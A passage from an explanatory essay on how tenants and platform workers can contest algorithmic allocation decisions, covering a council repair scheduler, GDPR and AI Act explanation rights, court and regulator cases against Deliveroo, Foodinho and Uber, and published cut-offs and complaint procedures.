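| Wrong data | The system lists her job as three hours instead of two | Her own record | Correct it and schedule the job again |
| Wrong application of the rule | The committee approved 20 visits a day in B, but the software planned 10 | The approved rule and the day's results | Fix the software and make up the missed visits |
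| Wrong rule | A dripping tap counts as much as a broken boiler | The options the committee refused, and who loses under each | The committee reconsiders the rule for everyone |
| Unauthorized rule-maker | The software sorts identical jobs by street name, and nobody approved that | The register of objectives, with its record of approvals | Suspend the setting until the committee decides |

Correcting wrong data may not get the tenant a visit, even if the correction is justified. With her job listed as three hours, the scheduler would always choose the two-hour jobs in B first. Once staff correct the record, she is one of 40 tenants with identical claims to 20 visits. If the council draws lots, her chance rises from zero to 50%, and the chance for each of the other 39 tenants falls from about 51% to 50%.

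Suppose a software update wrongly restores the old penalty for a day, so technicians do 80 jobs in A and 10 in B instead of 60 and 20. Ten tenants in B miss a visit. The council can make up all ten visits the next day, including for tenants who haven't complained, by doing 40 jobs in A and 30 in B. Over the two days, each district gets what the committee approved. But the 20 tenants in A who lose a visit on the second day are probably not the ones who gained one on the first, so the council should tell them why they are waiting.

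A complaints officer can't settle a complaint that the allocation rule itself is wrong. If the officer sends a technician to a tenant who argues well, another tenant loses a visit and the rule stays the same. The complaint has to reach people who can change the rule's weights.

**Unauthorized rule-maker.** The tenant can challenge the sorting by street name without proving it unfair, by pointing out that the approval column in the register is blank. The committee could still approve the setting, but it would have to explain to tenants on Windmill Lane why those on Abbey Road always come first. Until it decides, the council could draw lots.

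### The right to an explanation

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is most useful for the first two challenges. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

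Article 15 lets people see their data and, for these automated decisions, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what that phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The credit agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good.

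The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

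That suggestion would suit the repair scheduler well. "Every job counts equally" is true but almost useless to the tenant. If the council told her that the same fault on Abbey Road would have brought a technician, she would know what to object to.

An allocation is harder to explain than a credit score, because the affected person's result also depends on the other 39 jobs in B. An expert in CK's case wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's explanation. But such lists can contain other people's data. The Court ruled that if an organization considers information protected, as other people's data or as a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake,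 as an Austrian provision generally did.

For a tenant to have these rights, the decision must affect her significantly, as a week without heating probably does and a dripping tap may not. The decision must also be solely automated, so an organization might hope to avoid Article 22 by having a dispatcher approve each schedule. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice made this harder by holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. By analogy, a schedule that dispatchers almost always follow might qualify too.

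An explanation also doesn't give her a better rule. Her tap could still be dripping after she has learned exactly how the scheduler treated her and a person has confirmed that it followed the committee's decision.

### Cases about riders and drivers

Most legal disputes over schedulers have come from delivery riders and drivers, whose income depends on the shifts and trips the software assigns them.

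In Italy, the delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders by reliability and by how often they worked at the busiest times. Riders with better rankings could book shifts earlier, and the others chose from what remained. Three unions sued, and in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully penalized riders who missed work, because it cut their access to shifts even if they had been sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The court awarded the unions €50,000. The unions succeeded by challenging the rule itself. Correcting data would not have helped, because the riders had missed their shifts and the software had applied the ranking as designed.

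In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery app Glovo, €2.6 million under privacy law. Foodinho scored its riders and let those with higher scores book shifts first. The authority found that the company had not properly explained the system, had not ensured that its results were accurate, and had given riders no adequate way to obtain human review or contest a decision. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, again partly because of how the company's software scored them and assigned orders.

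In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It ordered Uber to explain how its software assigned trips and set fares, and Ola to explain its use of earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". It rejected the companies' trade secrecy objections. The court also found that Uber had cut off some drivers for alleged fraud with little more than symbolic human involvement. Having a dispatcher click "approve" on every schedule therefore might not satisfy a similar court if a council's allocations were challenged.

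Uber's account suspensions later led to a much larger penalty. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes a 2026 decision by the Dutch data protection authority. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. The case did not concern how Uber divided trips among its drivers.

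In all these cases the workers won information, money or human review of the decision. None of the courts or authorities wrote a new formula for dividing the work, which would have required them to decide whose claim to a shift was stronger.

### The Platform Work Directive

A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, deals with such systems more directly. It covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU by the figure Simet and Bacciarelli use. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. Workers can also have a human review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

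The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. This gives workers a way to challenge a rule before it takes effect, which the GDPR does not clearly provide.

Some evidence suggests that human review is worthwhile. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on self-reports, but even a much lower error rate would be serious for people who lose their income while they wait to be cleared.

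Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed the December 2, 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1. Judging by Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, the fourth appears to be Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft.

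Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, a rider there generally can't enforce it against a private company, but the GDPR still applies. The directive wouldn't help the tenant on Windmill Lane in any country, because it covers people who work through an app, and she is waiting for a repair.

### The AI Act and its postponement

Annex III of the AI Act lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including allocating tasks to workers based on their individual behavior or personal traits. A system that gives the best shifts to the most reliable riders would fit that description if it counts as AI, but one that sends the nearest technician probably would not.

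Strict duties for these systems, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them to December 2, 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready.

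Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. As quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a dispatcher's approval would not remove the right. But Article 86 does not give people a right to have the decision changed. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

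It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, doesn't postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, so formally the article has applied since August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and most of the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A company could argue that it has no "high-risk system" to explain until December 2027. A worker with a complaint now would do better to rely on the GDPR.

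### Outside the European Union

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restriction on solely automated decisions. When such a decision has a significant effect on someone, the organization must inform them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A British council that scheduled repairs without human involvement would therefore have to let tenants contest significant decisions, but the Act does not require the council to change its priorities if a tenant's complaint is about the scheduling rule itself.

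The International Labour Organization has also adopted a treaty on platform work, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it. Like the EU directive, the treaty would protect workers but not tenants.

A tenant's legal rights therefore depend on where she lives, how serious the fault in her home is and how much the dispatcher does. The council can avoid most of these uncertainties by creating its own way for tenants to contest the schedule.

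### Cut-offs that people can check

One useful step is to publish the cut-off after each allocation, meaning the position in the queue at which the resource ran out. Ireland's university admissions service publishes the lowest points score that earned a place on each course, so applicants can compare it with their own.

If the committee decides to rank District B's jobs by how long each tenant has waited, the council could publish this notice: "20 visits in District B. We visited everyone who had waited six days or more, and drew lots for the remaining two visits among the five tenants who had waited five days." A tenant who had waited seven days without a visit would then know there was an error in her record or in the software, without needing the formula or anyone else's data.

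A cut-off can also reveal a bad rule. Under the council's original settings, an honest notice would have read, "We did every one-hour job and 10 of the 40 two-hour jobs." Tenants in B would soon have asked why the length of a job mattered so much.

Cut-offs become more complicated when some people are in more than one queue. Banerjee, Eichhorn and Kempe (2023) study this case in *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas*. Each queue has a fixed number of places and its own order of priority. An allocation is valid if it stays within those numbers, serves only eligible people, never gives a queue's place to someone while a person higher in that queue goes unserved, and could not serve an extra person without dropping someone else.

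Each queue has two thresholds. The inner threshold is the position of the lowest-priority person who got one of the queue's places. The outer threshold is the position of the highest-priority person who got nothing from any queue. If an organization publishes both, people can check the result whether or not they were served.

For example, suppose the council reserves one visit for heating faults and one for tenants over 75. Ana, Ben and Cara are in the heating queue, in that order. Ana and Dev are in the over-75 queue, also in that order. Two plans are valid:

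| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heating visit | Ana | Ben |
| Over-75 visit | Dev | Ana |
| Left out | Ben and Cara | Cara and Dev |
| Inner thresholds (heating, over-75) | 1st, 2nd | 2nd, 1st |
| Outer thresholds (heating, over-75) | 2nd, nobody left out | 3rd, 2nd |

Ana gets a visit under both plans and Cara under neither. The rules do not determine whether Ben or Dev gets the other visit. If the software chose plan 1 because of the order in which it read the names, Ben can fairly object that nobody decided he should lose to Dev. The council needs a further rule, such as drawing lots, to choose between them.

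Banerjee and colleagues prove that every valid plan serves the same number of people. Switching to another valid plan to include someone who was left out therefore means dropping someone else, as with Ben and Dev. A complaints officer who upholds Ben's objection needs to know this before promising him a visit.

They also show that a computer can quickly check whether a person must be served under every valid plan. One test is whether one of her queues has more places than people ahead of or level with her. But checking whether she could be served under at least one valid plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. This is awkward, because a rejected person wants to know whether she could have been helped without breaking the rules. A solver could probably still answer that question for lists as short as the council's.

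It is easy to find the valid plan whose lowest-ranked recipient is as high in the queue as possible, but NP-hard to find the one whose highest-ranked person left out is as low as possible. An organization can still publish both thresholds for a plan it already has, since staff can read them off the list.

If the council also promised never to serve anyone ahead of a higher-priority tenant, it would have to keep visits free in case more urgent requests arrived later in the day. Banerjee and colleagues show that such a strict promise can waste a share of places that doesn't shrink as the program grows. By accepting a few violations, an organization can keep the expected total of wasted places and violations below a limit that doesn't depend on how many people apply. Their method assumes the organization knows how likely each kind of request is. The council should therefore publish a cut-off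 for each round of scheduling and say how many tenants missed out because of when they called.

When there are very few places, disclosing the cut-off may identify someone. If the council has one emergency flat, the cut-off is the position of the person who got it. An independent reviewer can check such cases instead.

### Getting a complaint to someone who can act on it

A public calculator lets people test a rule before they have a complaint. A web calculator for the score used to allocate livers in the UK showed one patient how age affected her priority, though the scheme gave her no way to appeal. A calculator for housing repairs would have to use the requests from a real past day, because each tenant's result depends on everyone else's requests. A tenant could enter her repair job, change the street or district, and see which changes affected the outcome.

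Collective complaints can reveal patterns that one person can't see. Under the original settings, a tenant in B knew only that nobody had come. If 20 tenants from each district had compared their experiences, they would probably have found that all 20 in A had been visited but only about five in B had. The Dutch investigation of Uber began when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, jointly submitted complaints from 171 French drivers. The council should accept complaints from tenants' groups and unions without requiring each member to show a personal error.

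Someone must then be able to change the weights. Staff can deal with the first two kinds of challenge, but they should pass complaints about the rule or its approval to the housing committee. The council could set a threshold, such as ten complaints in three months that raise the same objection. Once complaints reached that threshold, the committee would have until a fixed date to change the rule or publish its reasons for keeping it.

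The council also needs a way to grant exceptions to the rule in unforeseen cases, such as a newborn baby in a home without heat. A duty officer could hold back two of the 100 technician hours each morning, and the scheduler would use the other 98 to plan 58 jobs in A and 20 in B. If the officer uses the two hours for an extra job in B, the total is 79 jobs instead of 80. If nobody needs them by noon, technicians can do two more jobs in A, which brings the total back to 80. The officer should record a reason for each exception, and the council should publish the number of exceptions in each district, because a large number would amount to a second, unpublished rule.

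### Gaming and trade secrets

People who know the rule may try to exploit it. If the council ranks jobs by waiting time, a tenant might report a fault before it exists to get a place in the queue. If boiler repairs come first, a tenant with a dripping tap might report a heating problem. The council can reduce this by relying on facts that are hard to invent and by having technicians record what they find. It can also publish its priorities while keeping some details of its fraud checks private.

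People adapt to secret rules too. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Human Rights Watch's research in about a dozen countries found drivers who accepted unsafe rides because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Those drivers were responding to what they believed the software rewarded. If a company published its rule, it could at least tell drivers when they may refuse a ride without a penalty, and drivers could hold the company to that.

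Suppliers may object that cut-offs and calculators reveal trade secrets. They are partly right about calculators, since three well-chosen tests were enough to show that the council's scheduler counted a job in B about the same as one in A. But the weight given to a repair in B is a public priority, and the council can publish it without revealing how the supplier's solver finds a plan quickly. The council should put this distinction in its contract. Where a real secret remains, showing it only to an authority or a court, as the Court of Justice has proposed, is a reasonable compromise, although the person affected must then trust someone else's assessment of it.

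### Delay and unequal complaints

The best-supported objection is that the process takes too long for people with urgent needs, such as a tenant with no heating. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, and that ruling became final, but she was still trying to get it enforced when the Court of Justice gave its own judgment in February 2025. Uber's drivers complained about events that began in 2018, and the appeal against the fine was still pending in late 2026.

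The council should therefore set separate deadlines. Staff could check a tenant's data and the day's cut-off within one working day, and emergencies could be handled through the exception route within hours. The committee might need two months to consider a complaint about the rule. Repairs should continue under the existing rule in the meantime, because one objection could otherwise hold up 80 repairs a day. The council should stop using the rule during that time only if the complaint shows that nobody approved the rule or that it puts someone in danger.

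Complaints can also make an allocation less fair. People with time, confidence and good English are more likely to complain. In Boston, schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates even to a survey. Suppose five tenants in B complain and the council gives each of them one of B's 20 daily visits. The other 35 tenants then share 15 visits, so their chance of getting one falls from 50% to 43%, and they may never find out why.

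Staff should treat a successful complaint as evidence that others in the same position may be affected. If one tenant shows that the system listed her two-hour job as three hours, staff should search for the same error in other records and correct those too. If the rule itself is the problem, the change should apply to the whole queue, and the person who complained should get no special reward. Tenants should be able to complain by phone, in their own language or through someone else.

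The council can test whether the procedure works by comparing the tenants who complain, and those who win, with all the tenants who missed a visit. If Districts A and B each have 20 missed visits a day, but three-quarters of the successful complaints come from A, the procedure probably favors A. Staff should then review a random sample of missed visits in both districts, including those of tenants who never complained.
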